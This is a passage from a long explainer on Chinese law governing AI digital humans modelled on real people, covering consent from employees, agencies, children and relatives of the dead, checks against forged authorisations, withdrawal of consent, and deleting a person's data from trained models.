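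Her colleague Zhou Fan thought that platforms probably give ordinary people the harshest version of the contract and give stars with agents a different one. Lin would be in the weaker group. The Civil Code doesn't allow people to give up their personality rights altogether, but that would help her only if she knew it and was willing to argue it against her employer.

### Why an endorsement contract is not enough

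Suppose the shop also has a one-year endorsement contract with a television cook. She agreed to two days of filming and let the shop use the footage and six photographs "in all media". The shop's marketing manager thinks this allows him to upload the photographs to the vendor and make a digital version of her.

The cook sold the right to use particular pictures and performances. A digital copy would create new performances every night of the year, with words she never spoke. Her fee was for two days of filming, which is evidence that she never agreed to that. "All media" could mean every place the shop may show the photographs, or every way of turning them into something new. Article 1021 favours the first meaning.

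A newer contract that expressly allows an "AI digital double" could be a valid likeness licence, but if it is vague, the parties could still dispute which channels and products it covers. The shop would also still need to give the cook the data notice and get her separate consent, unless she had already received the notice and agreed specifically to the processing. The shop would do better to sign a short additional agreement with her than to rely on the old contract in court.

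### When an agency signs

Many livestreamers have contracts with agencies known in China as MCNs (multi-channel networks), which find them work and negotiate with brands. An agency may offer to sign everything on a performer's behalf. Huang singles this out as a case where a company needs to think carefully about how to obtain the performer's own separate consent.

An agency can sign a likeness licence if the performer has authorised it to license her likeness in this way. A general power to arrange advertising work may not be enough. Consent to data processing is more personal, because the PIPL requires the individual to agree voluntarily and with full knowledge. If only the agency received the notice, the performer may not have known that her face would be scanned, so it is hard to see how she could have consented.

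The agency could answer that the PIPL doesn't expressly forbid people to consent through a representative. That argument may hold if the performer has read the notice and authorised the agency to accept that particular project. A standing power to consent to any future scan would look much more like the bundled consent that the law is meant to prevent.

The practical solution is for the agency and the performer both to sign the licence, and for the performer to sign the consent form herself. The agency's signature is useful because she may have given it exclusive control over her commercial work. The licence should also cover what happens if the management contract ends first, since the company could otherwise end up paying an agency that no longer represents her.

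### Whether an employee can refuse

Lin's consent must be voluntary, but she may worry that she would lose shifts or miss a promotion if she refused. That worry can be reasonable even if her manager never threatens her. For this reason, European data protection regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely. The PIPL has no special rule on employees' consent, and it is uncertain how a Chinese court would treat Lin's case.

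The PIPL lets employers handle personal information without consent where this is necessary for managing staff under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. Attendance records might qualify. A digital presenter is a sales tool, so the shop would struggle to justify it as staff management, even with a clause in the employee handbook.

The 60,000 yuan fee could help either side. It suggests that Lin genuinely bargained, especially as it is five times the Mirafans reference price. But it is also a lot of money for a sales assistant, and she may feel unable to refuse it if she suspects that the shop will replace her with a digital presenter anyway.

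The shop can reduce the doubt by making refusal easy. Someone other than Lin's manager should make the offer, and the shop should ask several employees instead of choosing one in advance. It should promise in writing that refusing will not affect pay, shifts or promotion, and be ready to use an invented presenter instead. Lin should have time to get advice, and her licence should be separate from her employment contract. A court might reasonably doubt that employees were free to refuse if every one the shop has ever asked has agreed.

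### Keeping proof

The shop may have to prove years later what Lin agreed to. It should keep the exact version of the notice she saw, the signed consent form and licence, the dates, the identity check and the impact assessment. A short video of Lin explaining the project in her own words would be better evidence than a ticked box. The assessment report must be kept for at least three years, but the other records may need to be kept longer because a dispute can begin after the licence ends. The shop should store these records apart from the scans, so that it can delete the scans and still show that it had permission to use them.

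新爪 advertises blockchain records of its authorisations. These can help to show that nobody has altered a file since it went onto the blockchain, but not that the right person signed it.

Officials in Beijing have begun testing a public version of such a file. In June 2026 an AI idol called Yuri (尤栗) received China's first "digital artist card" in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, under a pilot that requires proof of identity and ownership. Zhang Zizhong, a researcher at Zhejiang University, told 孙 that files on digital characters could list where the face and voice came from, how long and how widely the operator may use them, whether the character may sell goods, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The shop could put the same details on a cover sheet for the vendor and Douyin.

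### Relying on someone else's paperwork

The vendor and Douyin may never meet Lin, so they depend on documents from the shop. Under the draft, the vendor would probably be the service provider and the shop the service user. According to Huang, Article 14 would require both to use data from lawful sources, for specific purposes and within a specific scope. CTILS says providers would have to sign service agreements with their technical supporters and users, setting out each side's duties on content security and on collecting, using and storing data.

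Commentaries on the draft do not describe an express duty to check the depicted person's signed consent. But a vendor that accepted a folder of photographs without asking where they came from would have trouble showing that its data had a lawful source. According to Chen Bing, the draft divides responsibility between providers and users on the principle that whoever actually controls the digital human is ultimately responsible. In Lin's case, this suggests the shop is responsible because it writes the scripts, though the vendor controls the model and could also misuse it.

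Service agreements usually deal with consent through a promise from the supplier. Huang advises retailers to have their suppliers guarantee that the depicted person's authorisation is genuine, complete and still valid, and to attach the authorisation to the main contract. The guarantee needs to cover continued validity because a licence that is valid at signing can expire while the presenter is still on air. Such a promise helps the shop recover its losses from the supplier, but it does not bind Lin, who never agreed to it and can still object to the use of her face.

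A company that buys a ready-made face should also check which document it has received. 元相新生, another licensing site, gives people a "digital performer certificate" after they submit their material. Its founder, Liu Xiao, told 南方都市报 that the certificate only shows that the site has registered the person and the material. A producer needs a further authorisation for each project, which the site issues after the person confirms the project and the producer pays. An advertiser with only the certificate therefore has no permission to use the face.

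### What Douyin and Tencent Cloud ask for

In August 2026 Douyin's group of platforms published a guide to creating and registering virtual characters in AI comic dramas. According to 新腕儿's *抖音系确权虚拟形象！虚拟人也有“身份证”？* (2026), rights holders can register a character before a dispute arises, which may lower the risk of the platform taking action against their series. Registering a character based on a real person requires that person's identity number and portrait photographs, and the person must know about the application. The guide covers drama characters, so it would not apply to Lin's livestream presenter.

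Asking for the depicted person's details is better than accepting a producer's word. But a person can know about an application without agreeing to it, and an identity number and photographs don't show how long or for what purposes the producer may use the face. The check also gives Douyin more of the person's information, so the platform needs its own lawful basis and a proper notice.

The guide is less strict about original characters. Ownership documents are optional, and a certificate is enough for the platform to begin its review. A producer who uses a real person's face without consent therefore has a reason to call the character original. To catch this, the platform would have to compare the face with those of real people, which works better for famous people than for others.

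Cloud vendors can leave consent checks to their customers. The digital human section of Tencent Cloud's *Privacy Policy* (2025) requires customers that upload sensitive data, such as facial scans, to guarantee that they have obtained all necessary consents on Tencent's behalf. If the guarantee proves false, the customer must cover Tencent's losses, including legal costs. These terms cover an international service aimed mainly at businesses in places such as Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong, so mainland customers may face a different procedure.

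Under these terms, Tencent doesn't ask for a signed form, which keeps costs low and lets the company serve many customers. But a thief can make the same guarantee as an honest customer, and is unlikely to be found and made to pay. A recorded statement would be a stronger check. The person says on video that she agrees to the project, and software compares her face and voice with the material the customer uploaded.

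### How checks fail

Published reports do not yet seem to include a proven case of a forged authorisation for a digital human, but forging one would not be difficult. Suppose Lin asks for another week to think. Her manager already has a copy of her identity card, her staff photograph and several examples of her signature. He signs the consent form for her and sends the vendor enough old livestream footage to build the presenter. Every name and number in the file is correct, so the vendor has no reason to doubt it. Douyin's check for drama characters might not catch him either, because he has the identity number and the photographs.

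Strangers can also collect much of this material. In October 2026 Beijing's market regulator warned that some offenders were taking selfies, videos and voice clips from social media to make virtual figures for advertising and livestream sales. Photographs of a person are therefore weak evidence that the person sent them.

A liveness check would make the manager's task harder, since Lin herself would have to face the camera, but he could still tell her the check was for the attendance system. The draft bans using digital humans to get past identity checks, but a more skilled fraudster might still use a digital copy of the victim to pass one.

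Checks can also fail when nothing has been forged. In the voice actor Yin's case, the agreement between the media company and the software company was genuine, so checking the signatures more closely would not have helped. The software company needed to ask whether Yin herself had agreed.

Face-licensing sites have had trouble even with their own records. 新京报 found that some performers on one site, 绘梦·星相, looked AI-generated. A drama producer wondered whether they were real people or whether someone had stolen the photographs. The site said it had used AI to make uniform display pictures and held signed contracts and identity details for the performers. That may well be true, but a buyer could not tell from the page. The newspaper also found three people aged 16 or 17 available for licensing on 元相新生, although the site's consent form barred anyone under 18. The site collected identity cards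 at registration, so it had their dates of birth.

The most useful extra check is to contact the depicted person directly. The vendor could call Lin on a number it had found independently, without her manager present, and ask what she had agreed to, for how long, and whether she had felt able to refuse. A ten-minute call would probably expose the forged form or, if Lin had signed it herself, might reveal that she did so under pressure.

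That is a small cost for a 60,000-yuan project, but it is harder to justify for the cheapest faces on 元相新生, which cost 50 yuan a use. Sites selling faces at such low prices can automate part of the job by sending each proposed project to the person for approval. 新爪 already does this. The performer has 24 hours to confirm, and the buyer can't download the material until they do. The request has to reach the performer's own phone, though, because otherwise someone who stole the photographs could approve it.

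## Consent for children and for people who have died

A vendor can't check consent with the depicted person if that person is a young child or has died. Under the law, a parent or other guardian decides for a young child. The law also specifies which relatives may object on behalf of someone who has died, but it doesn't make clear who may agree.

### Children under 14

According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft would require a parent's or guardian's separate consent before anyone uses the personal information of a child under 14 for modelling, image generation or scene construction. Article 28 of the PIPL, translated in Prighter's *Article 28* (2025), treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, including an ordinary class photograph as well as a face scan.

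The draft's rule combines two existing duties. Article 31 of the PIPL requires consent from a parent or other guardian, as well as special rules for handling children's information. The requirement that this consent be separate comes from Article 29. A studio that makes a digital human of a child therefore already needs separate consent from a parent or other guardian.

A studio would also find it harder to argue that a contract can replace consent for a child. The CAC's August 2026 draft for very large data handlers gives that argument some support for adults, but it requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. It also requires these companies to give guardians an easy way to grant and withdraw consent.

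Suppose a toy company wants a digital copy of Duoduo, an invented nine-year-old with a large following on an account her mother runs. Her mother can consent to the scan and sign the licence, but the company probably still can't use the copy to recommend its toys. The Advertising Law forbids using children under ten as endorsers, and a digital copy of Duoduo that recommends toys would probably count as one.

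Her mother also has a conflict of interest, since she earns money from the account. In *儿童信息保护监护人替代同意制度的检视与优化*, 朱奎 (2022) criticised the law for doing too little to check guardians in such cases and for ignoring the child's own will. The Civil Code requires guardians to act in the child's best interests and to respect the child's real wishes as far as age and intelligence allow. But nobody has to confirm that the mother has done so before she signs.

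Another article on guardians' consent, *未成年人个人信息保护中监护人同意规则的检视与完善*, proposes stronger and weaker forms of consent for different kinds of information. The stronger form would suit a realistic copy of a child that can be made to say anything. The toy company could already ask Duoduo without her mother answering for her, and drop the project if she dislikes the idea.

Proposed rules on children's internet use may not help Duoduo much. A State Council draft of September 2026 would ban platforms from offering livestream publishing to under-16s, according to 央视新闻's *视频丨未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网* (2026). That would stop a child from broadcasting, but it might not stop a company from broadcasting a copy of the child from the company's own account.

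### Teenagers aged 14 to 17

A child leaves the PIPL's special category at 14 but is still a minor. Bird & Bird's *China*, a guide to children's law, notes that adulthood begins at 18 under Article 17 of the Civil Code. The two permissions can therefore need signatures from different people.

| Age | Consent to use the data | Licence for likeness or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | Parent or guardian | Parent or guardian signs for the child |
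| 8 to 13 | Parent or guardian | Usually needs a parent's or guardian's agreement |
| 14 to 17 | Probably the teenager alone | Usually needs a parent's or guardian's agreement |
| 16 or 17 and living mainly on their own earnings | The teenager | The teenager |

A 15-year-old's face scan is biometric data, so the company needs separate consent, but at that age Article 31 no longer requires it to come from a parent. The licence, however, is a contract, and the Civil Code lets minors aged eight and over make contracts by themselves only if the contract purely benefits them or suits their age and intelligence. Licensing a digital double for two years almost certainly doesn't suit a 15-year-old in the way that buying a notebook does.

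If the child signs a licence without her parents' consent, it takes effect only if they later approve it. The company can ask them to approve it within 30 days, and silence counts as refusal. The Advertising Law separately requires a guardian's written consent to use a minor's name or image in an advertisement.

It is less certain that the teenager can consent to the data processing without a parent. The paper that proposed stronger and weaker consent also classes a guardian's consent as a juridical act (法律行为), the Civil Code's term for an act meant to change someone's legal position. If a teenager's own consent is also a juridical act, the same limits on capacity might apply to it, and a parent would have to approve both documents. But if parents had to approve everything until 18, there would be little reason for Article 31 to require parental consent only under 14. Companies can avoid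 the question by having the teenager and a parent sign both documents.

This affects the 16- and 17-year-olds whom Beijing News reporters found on a face-licensing site. If they live on their parents' money, a buyer who has only their signatures probably has no valid licence.

A company that made a digital human of a 13-year-old with a parent's consent should ask for the child's own consent when the child turns 14. The PIPL doesn't specify whether the parent's consent continues, but at 14 the child can make decisions about the data and may dislike what the parent agreed to.

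### Which relatives can act for the dead

Under the Civil Code, a person's capacity to hold rights ends at death, and relatives can't inherit personality rights. The law still protects some of the dead person's interests by letting relatives sue. Chinese courts allowed such suits before the Code. In 1989 the Supreme People's Court held that the mother of a singer known as the Lotus Girl (荷花女), who had died in the 1940s, could sue over a novel that damaged her daughter's reputation.

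Article 994 of the Civil Code now covers the name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains of the dead, among other interests. It sets this order:

1. The spouse, children and parents may sue.
2. Other close relatives may sue only if the dead person has no spouse or children and both parents have died. They are siblings, grandparents and grandchildren.

The article doesn't list the voice, but since courts protect a living person's voice through the rules on likeness, they would probably do the same for a dead person's.

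The order in which relatives may sue can exclude the one who cares most. *AI 复活的诉求机制、伦理困境与价值指引* (黄金泉, 2026), a philosophy paper on copying the dead, mentions 吴伍六, a video blogger who made a digital human of his late grandmother. He could not sue over a copy that demeaned her if any of her children were alive, because the right to sue would go to them first.

This protection has no fixed time limit, but fewer people can enforce it as the relatives die. 黄金泉 imagines a digital Confucius explaining his ideas on education. No living person is closely enough related to Confucius to sue under Article 994. A digital copy of a singer who died last year is much riskier.

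Article 49 of the PIPL lets close relatives consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. A daughter could ask a studio to give her her late father's recordings or to delete them. The article doesn't expressly let her consent to a new use of them.

A copy of someone who has died may also need data about living people. A chatbot built from a grandmother's messages would learn from the replies of everyone who wrote to her. If a company builds the chatbot, those people keep their own rights under the PIPL.

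### Whether the draft covers the dead

The published accounts of the draft describe no rule on dead people. State radio's report, Huang's guide and CTILS all discuss its chapter on rights without mentioning the dead. An express rule is therefore unlikely, but summaries can omit clauses, so a company planning a digital copy of a dead person should search the official Chinese text for 死者 ("the deceased") and 近亲属 ("close relatives").

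The consent rule is hard to apply to people who have died, because they can no longer consent. Read strictly, it would ban every digital copy of someone who died without consenting. It more likely leaves the matter to the Civil Code and the PIPL, because a regulator is unlikely to ban the whole industry that makes these copies without saying so. 黄金泉 describes that industry as fairly complete, with prices from a few yuan to tens of thousands.

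The draft's other rules could still apply. Its ban on virtual relatives for minors would probably stop a company from offering a ten-year-old a digital copy of her dead mother, even if the whole family agreed.

### The copies of 2024

In March 2024, internet users published AI videos in which several dead entertainers appeared to speak to their fans, including the singer and actor Qiao Renliang (乔任梁), the singer Coco Lee (李玟) and the actor Godfrey Gao (高以翔). Qiao's father told Chinese media that the makers had not asked the family and that the video reopened a wound. He wanted it removed. Gao's family also objected.

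Article 994 would have given Qiao's father a claim even if the makers meant the videos as tributes. The article protects likeness separately from reputation, and a flattering copy still uses a likeness. A kind tone might reduce what a court ordered them to pay.

People closer to the deceased made other copies. The musician Bao Xiaobai (包小柏) taught himself to use AI to recreate his late daughter, and the company SenseTime had a copy of its late founder, Tang Xiao'ou (汤晓鸥), give a speech at a company meeting. Bao was one of the people Article 994 entitles to object. SenseTime was not a relative, so it would have needed the family's agreement to be legally safe, however well its staff had known Tang.

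### A copy that deceives a living relative

One widely shared video showed an elderly woman talking with a digital human that she believed was a living relative. Families may do this out of kindness, when they fear that news of a death would make an old person ill. But it also involves the person being deceived, who hasn't agreed to it.

If the copied relative is her child, she is also among those with the first right to object under Article 994. She can't use that right because nobody has told her that the child has died. The other relatives may all have signed, but the company would be relying on a family agreement that left out the mother.

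The draft's permanent "digital human" label would undo the deception if she could read and understand it. The label requirement might not apply to a copy that a grandson runs on his own computer, since the draft covers services to the public. A company that sells regular conversations with the copy may also fall under the interim measures on human-like AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that those measures give elderly users heightened protection. The CAC's December 2025 draft of the measures would have banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives, so a company would need to check whether the final text keeps that ban.

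### Relatives' consent or the dead person's wishes

Some people think relatives' consent should be enough. Most people die without leaving instructions about digital copies, and almost nobody who died before 2020 could have imagined one. Requiring permission given before death would therefore prevent a widow from hearing a digital copy of her husband read a favourite poem, even if he would have loved the idea. His relatives knew him, they will suffer if the copy is cruel or vulgar, and the law already gives them the role of protecting him.

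The opposing view is that the right to object doesn't include the right to license. Article 994 lets a son stop others from abusing his dead father's likeness, but it doesn't give him ownership of it. If personality rights can't pass to heirs, it is hard to explain how the son could sell them. A digital copy also produces new statements in the father's voice, perhaps for a political cause or a product he hated, and the father can't correct them.

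The heirs' financial interest makes this argument stronger. 黄金泉 notes that Michael Jackson died in 2009 with debts of 500 million dollars, and that his estate was worth more than 1.5 billion by 2014. Heirs with that much at stake are poor judges of whether he would have wanted another concert. 黄金泉 would respect the dead person's wishes and the family's feelings, require lawful authorisation, and keep the technology from serving mainly commercial interests.

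Current law doesn't fully support either view. Article 49 of the PIPL puts the dead person's arrangements ahead of the relatives' rights, but only for data. Article 994 doesn't mention wishes the person expressed while alive, though a court would probably consider them if they were clear and in writing.

The Civil Code's rule on organ donation offers a possible compromise. If a person refused while alive, nobody may donate their organs. If they never refused, their spouse, adult children and parents may jointly decide to donate, in writing. The same rule would work well for private memorials, but it seems too lenient for advertisements and concerts, which don't save lives as organ donation can. For those uses, it is reasonable to require the person's own permission, given while alive.

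People who license a digital double can specify in the licence what happens to it after they die. The shop assistant Lin's licence for the kitchenware presenter doesn't cover her death during its 24 months. An added line could end the licence at her death or name the person who may decide what happens then.

### When relatives disagree

Suppose a singer dies, leaving a widow, an adult daughter, a father and a brother. The widow licenses a digital copy of the singer for a concert tour. The daughter agrees, but the father objects. Article 994 doesn't rank spouses, children and parents or let a majority of them decide, so the father can sue even though the other two have agreed. The brother can't sue while any of the three is alive.

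The father might or might not win. The promoter would argue that the tour doesn't infringe anything because the widow approved it, and the father would answer that she had no right to license. A court would probably look for evidence of what the singer wanted, and might be more tolerant of a restrained tribute than of a copy that sold cosmetics between songs.

The father and the widow could also disagree about the data. He might ask the vendor to delete his son's recordings while she asks it to keep them. Article 49 gives both of them rights but doesn't specify whose request prevails.

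The promoter should get written agreement from all three before it builds anything, and give up the tour if any of them refuses. Even that wouldn't satisfy everyone who loved the singer. If he had lived for twenty years with a partner he never married, the partner would have no claim under Article 994, and the promoter would have no legal duty to ask for the partner's consent.

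## Withdrawing consent

A person who agreed to be depicted by a digital human may later want it gone. In the kitchenware shop example, suppose Lin still works there but is tired of customers quoting things to her that only the presenter said. Ten months into her 24-month licence, she writes to withdraw her consent. The shop must decide whether to take the presenter off air, what to delete, and how much of the fee Lin should return. The answers differ under China's data rules and its likeness rules.

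### What the draft would require

Digital Policy Alert reports three consequences of withdrawal under Article 7 of the draft:

- The company would have to delete the person's information.
- It could not keep that information in any form.
- It would have to cancel the digital human unless otherwise agreed.

段 and colleagues call the cancellation 注销, which normally means closing an account or registration permanently. So pausing the presenter until Lin changed her mind would probably not be enough.

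It is unclear from the published accounts who may agree otherwise. Chinese statutes often express such an exception as 另有约定, which normally refers to an agreement between the parties whose relationship the rule governs. Here those would be the depicted person and the company that relied on her consent. Anyone who wants to use the exception would need to check whether the official Chinese text names the parties, and whether they can agree before the person withdraws consent or only afterwards.

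The right to withdraw consent probably belongs to the depicted person, although Digital Policy Alert refers to "users". It would give her little protection if the shop and its vendor could agree to keep the digital presenter without her consent.

It is also unclear what the parties may agree to. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the exception covers cancelling the digital human but not deleting the data. A recognisable presenter contains Lin's face and voice, which are her personal information, so if the shop must delete all of that information, no agreement can keep the presenter as it is. Lin and the shop could still agree to give the figure an invented face and voice and keep its apron, virtual kitchen and product demonstrations.

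A broader reading would let Lin promise in her licence that the presenter will stay on air for 24 months even if she withdraws consent. Every company would then put that promise in its standard form. This reading would also conflict with the PIPL, so companies would be unwise to rely on it.

The ban on keeping information "in any form" probably covers only the material used to build and run the figure. Read literally, it would also require the shop to destroy Lin's signed consent form, its best proof that the first ten months were lawful. That reading would also conflict with other parts of the draft, since Huang notes that Articles 15, 17 and 23 involve keeping logs and helping with inspections.

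A depicted person who dies during the licence can no longer withdraw consent. 段 and colleagues list rules on using the personality interests of the dead among the draft's additions. The draft is therefore more likely to contain an express rule on the dead than the other accounts of it suggest, but 段 and colleagues do not report whether relatives could demand cancellation.

### Withdrawal under the PIPL

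Lin can already withdraw consent under Article 15 of the PIPL, which applies whenever a company relies on consent. The company must offer a convenient way to withdraw. Withdrawal does not invalidate what the company has already done with the information, so the shop's ten months of livestreams remain lawful.

Article 47 then requires the company to delete the information without waiting for a request, unless a retention period set by a law or administrative regulation has not ended or deletion is technically difficult. In either case, the company may only store the information and keep it secure, so the shop could not use stored recordings to run the presenter.

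Lin can withdraw part of her consent. Her consent form offered three separate choices, so she could stop the vendor from training other models on her voice while leaving the presenter on air.

It is less clear whether the shop must take down old clips. The shop could argue that Article 15 protects them because it published them before Lin withdrew. But under Article 4 of the PIPL, storing information and making it public both count as processing, so the shop is still processing Lin's image while a clip stays on its Douyin page. The safer view is that the shop must take the clips down, which the licence would require anyway within 30 days of ending. Douyin may need to keep a non-public copy, because China's online trading rules require livestream platforms to keep recordings of sales streams for at least three years.

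The largest companies may soon have more specific duties. Article 12 of the CAC's August 2026 draft on large data handlers would make them show each person a structured list of the information that person has agreed to share, with the purposes and methods of handling it, so that the person can choose which consent to withdraw. The companies would also have to delete information promptly on request or, if they had a good reason not to, reply within 15 working days, according to 人民邮电报's *个人信息保护分层治理体系迎来制度完善* (2026). The draft would not cover the shop, but Pan Helin (盘和林), a government adviser on the telecoms economy, told the newspaper that it would cover Douyin.

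The shop asked for Lin's separate consent and told her in writing that she could withdraw it at any time. It therefore has a weak argument that it can rely on its contract with her instead, which would leave her with no consent to withdraw.

### Ending a likeness licence early

Article 1022 of the Civil Code governs the licence. If a licence has no clear term, either party may end it at any time with reasonable notice. If it has a clear term, as Lin's does, the depicted person may end it early only for a good reason (正当理由), again with reasonable notice. She must compensate the other party for any loss this causes, unless she is not responsible for the reason.

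The Code does not define a good reason. Lin would almost certainly have one if the shop used the presenter to sell slimming tea, which her licence forbids, and she would owe no compensation for ending the licence. She would probably also have one if viewers mistook the presenter for her and began to harass her. If she wanted a more private life, a court might accept the reason but still make her compensate the shop for its loss. An offer of 90,000 yuan from a rival shop would probably not qualify.

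Lin would not need Article 1022 if she resigned, because her licence already requires the shop to take the presenter offline when she leaves the job. But the licence does not cover what would happen to the fee, which she and the shop should have settled before she signed.

### Who gets the 35,000 yuan

Suppose the shop paid the whole 60,000 yuan on the day of the first broadcast. Over 24 months, that is 2,500 yuan a month, so Lin has earned 25,000 yuan after ten months. The other 35,000 yuan is for the remaining 14 months.

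| Rule | The presenter | Lin's data | The 35,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPL, Articles 15 and 47 | The shop can no longer run it on her data | The shop deletes it, or only stores it if an exception applies | No rule |
| Civil Code, Article 1022, with a good reason | The licence ends after reasonable notice | No rule | Lin probably returns it |
| Civil Code, Article 1022, without a good reason | The licence continues to month 24 | No rule | Lin keeps it |
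| Draft, Article 7 | The shop cancels it unless otherwise agreed | The shop deletes it and keeps nothing | No reported rule |

The shop paid for 24 months and received ten, so returning the 35,000 yuan would be a refund, not a penalty. If Lin ended the licence because the shop had broken it, she could claim her lost fee as damages, so she might keep some or all of the money.

Lin could owe more than the refund if she also had to compensate the shop. Suppose the shop paid the vendor 48,000 yuan to build the presenter and expected to use it for the full term. If the same proportion applies, 28,000 yuan of that cost was wasted. If Lin had to pay this as well as the refund, she would owe 63,000 yuan, more than her entire fee.

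The shop would have to take reasonable steps to limit its loss. If the vendor could reuse half the work for an invented presenter, the wasted cost would fall to 14,000 yuan and Lin's total to 49,000. The shop also could not claim both its building costs and all the profit it had hoped to make, because it had to pay those costs to earn that profit.

### Which rule should prevail

The statutes conflict most clearly if Lin has no good reason for withdrawing consent. Under the Civil Code, her licence would continue for another 14 months, but under the PIPL, the shop must stop using the data the presenter runs on. The best answer is probably to take the presenter off air and use the Civil Code to decide who pays.

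Cheng Xiao's distinction between data consent and a licence of personality rights supports this division. He adds that the rules on revoking a declaration of intent, the kind of statement that forms a contract, do not automatically apply to data consent. It would follow that Lin does not need a good reason under Article 1022 to withdraw her data consent, and that withdrawing it does not release her from the financial terms of the licence.

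The usual rules for choosing between statutes do not settle the matter. The PIPL is newer and deals specifically with data, but Article 1022 deals specifically with likeness licences. The practical consequences are a better guide. A court can compensate the shop, but money is a poor remedy for Lin if the presenter keeps saying new things in her voice every night. A court that kept the licence in force would also be telling the shop to process sensitive information without consent.

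The good-reason test could still determine how much Lin owes, although the shop could object that the test is pointless if anyone can avoid it by withdrawing their data consent. If Lin had a good reason that was not attributable to her, she would return at most the unearned fee. Otherwise, she would return that fee and compensate the shop for its reasonable losses.

Singapore's data protection act takes a similar approach. Under the section reproduced in LawPlayer's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012 s 16* (2012), people may withdraw consent at any time on reasonable notice. The organisation must tell them the likely consequences and may not prohibit them from withdrawing, but any legal consequences of withdrawal still apply. A Singaporean shop could therefore still claim under its contract after its presenter withdraws consent.

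Compensation needs a limit, or only rich people could afford to withdraw. If the licence had set a 200,000 yuan charge for withdrawal, Lin could never have used her right to withdraw. Chinese courts can reduce an agreed sum that is excessive, and the Supreme People's Court generally treats a sum more than 30 per cent above the actual loss as excessive. If the shop's loss beyond the fee was 28,000 yuan, a charge above 36,400 yuan would be open to challenge.

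The draft could not change this balance much, because it ranks below both statutes. Its exception for other agreements could not remove Lin's right to withdraw under the PIPL. The draft does not appear to address money, but that would not cancel the shop's claim under the Civil Code. Its ban on keeping data in any form would also be open to challenge where Article 47 of the PIPL allows storage. In a comment on platform liability, CTILS asks for clearer guidance on how the draft fits with the Civil Code, and withdrawal needs the same guidance.

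### Removing a person from a trained model

The vendor could delete every recording of Lin and still have a working digital presenter, because it has made other things from the recordings. It must deal with each of those separately.

The source material is the easiest part to delete because the face scan, two hours of speech and video of Lin's gestures are ordinary files. The vendor can delete them once it has found every copy, including backups and anything it sent to a subcontractor.

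Software has also extracted features from those files. A voice-cloning system may turn speech into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how a person sounds. A face system may keep a three-dimensional mesh of the head. This extracted data is small and easy to overlook, and some systems can use it to produce new speech or images without the original files.

The vendor may also have fine-tuned a model, meaning it trained a general model further on Lin's recordings. The result is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If the vendor made a separate copy of the model for Lin, it can delete that copy. If it kept the changes in a small add-on file called an adapter, it can delete the adapter without changing the general model.

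A shared model is much harder to clean. In a speech model trained on Lin and thousands of other people, her recordings have influenced parameters that also help to produce everyone else's speech. The vendor then has three main options:

- **Retrain the model without her.** This is the most reliable method, but it can be very expensive, and the vendor might have to repeat it whenever someone else withdrew.
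- **Train the model to forget her.** Researchers call this machine unlearning. The vendor adjusts the existing model until it stops reproducing Lin, while trying not to damage its other voices. This costs less than retraining, but it is harder to prove that nothing of her remains.
- **Block the output.** A filter refuses requests for Lin's voice but leaves the model unchanged.

Filters are the weakest of these. The intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (游云庭, 2026) discusses models trained on public photographs of faces in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, an article on the Supreme People's Court guidelines. Such a model can easily match faces to names and produce new pictures of the same people, so a ban on generating celebrities is only a superficial barrier. Someone who obtained a copy of the model without the filter could generate pictures of them again.

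A vendor that claims to have removed Lin's voice from its model should be able to show test results. It could generate the same sentences before and after the removal and use speaker-recognition software to score how closely each version matches her real voice. It should also check that other voices still sound right and that a little further training does not bring Lin's back. A single failed request for "Lin's voice" would prove very little, since the model might still produce it under another label.

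Once a video is published, viewers may save or repost clips that neither the shop nor Douyin can find. Unlearning does not prevent a stranger from cloning Lin from an old clip with a model that was never trained on her.

Refusing in advance may help with future models. Under Article 6 of the court guidelines, as You explains, training a model on public personal information within reasonable limits generally does not infringe a person's rights unless the person has clearly refused. He doubts that this rule can fully cover faces and voices, because the PIPL sets stricter requirements for sensitive information. If Lin published a clear refusal, a developer would have a harder time defending the use of her clips to train its next model, but her refusal would not change an existing model.

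Under Article 47, the vendor cannot plausibly say that deleting Lin's own adapter is technically difficult. It could more plausibly say this about a shared model, but Article 47 would then allow it only to store and protect her information. On a strict reading, it would have to stop using the whole model, including for its other customers.

The vendor would probably answer that the parameters are not personal information. The PIPL excludes anonymised information from its definition, and nobody can read Lin's name or face in a list of parameters. That argument is reasonable if the model can no longer reproduce her, but the information is hard to call anonymous if the model still speaks in her voice on request.

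The draft Beijing standard on digital humans would require makers to irrecoverably delete all related data when a service stops, "including" training, annotation and configuration data. It does not mention trained models or published videos, so it is unclear whether those must be deleted too. A vendor could delete everything on the list and keep a model that still sounds like Lin.

A separate adapter for each person would make the licence's ban on using Lin's recordings in other models easier to follow and check. The licence should also name the extracted features, because a vendor may not consider them "recordings".

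### Whether withdrawal makes investment unsafe

Businesses object that they cannot build a product on permission that may be withdrawn. Huang thinks the tension between stable authorisation and the right to withdraw is the issue that most deserves attention in practice. A cosmetics company might spend two million yuan on an actress's digital double and book advertising for a national launch. If she could withdraw consent the week before the launch, she could threaten to do so unless the company paid her a higher fee. She might also change her mind in good faith after the company had spent the money.

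This risk already exists without the draft, because the PIPL has allowed people to withdraw consent since 2021. Companies that hire human presenters face a similar risk, since a court will not normally force a presenter to go on camera and will order compensation instead. If the company could claim its wasted costs from the actress, she would have much less reason to threaten withdrawal to get a higher fee.

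Companies can also limit their losses from a withdrawal. Huang advises them to agree in advance on its consequences, including how they will delete the data, take the figure offline, and handle old material and model parameters. If the shop had paid Lin 2,500 yuan at the end of each month, it would have had no unearned fee to recover after ten months. It could also have had the vendor build a virtual kitchen and product demonstrations that worked with any presenter. A clear shutdown schedule would protect both sides, as long as it did not delay the withdrawal for months.

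The objection is stronger for finished works. Suppose an actor licenses a digital double for a film, approves every scene, and withdraws consent a year after the release. Removing the double could destroy the work of hundreds of other people, and the double will never say anything in the film that the actor has not already approved. Article 15 protects the making of the film, but less clearly protects its continued distribution.

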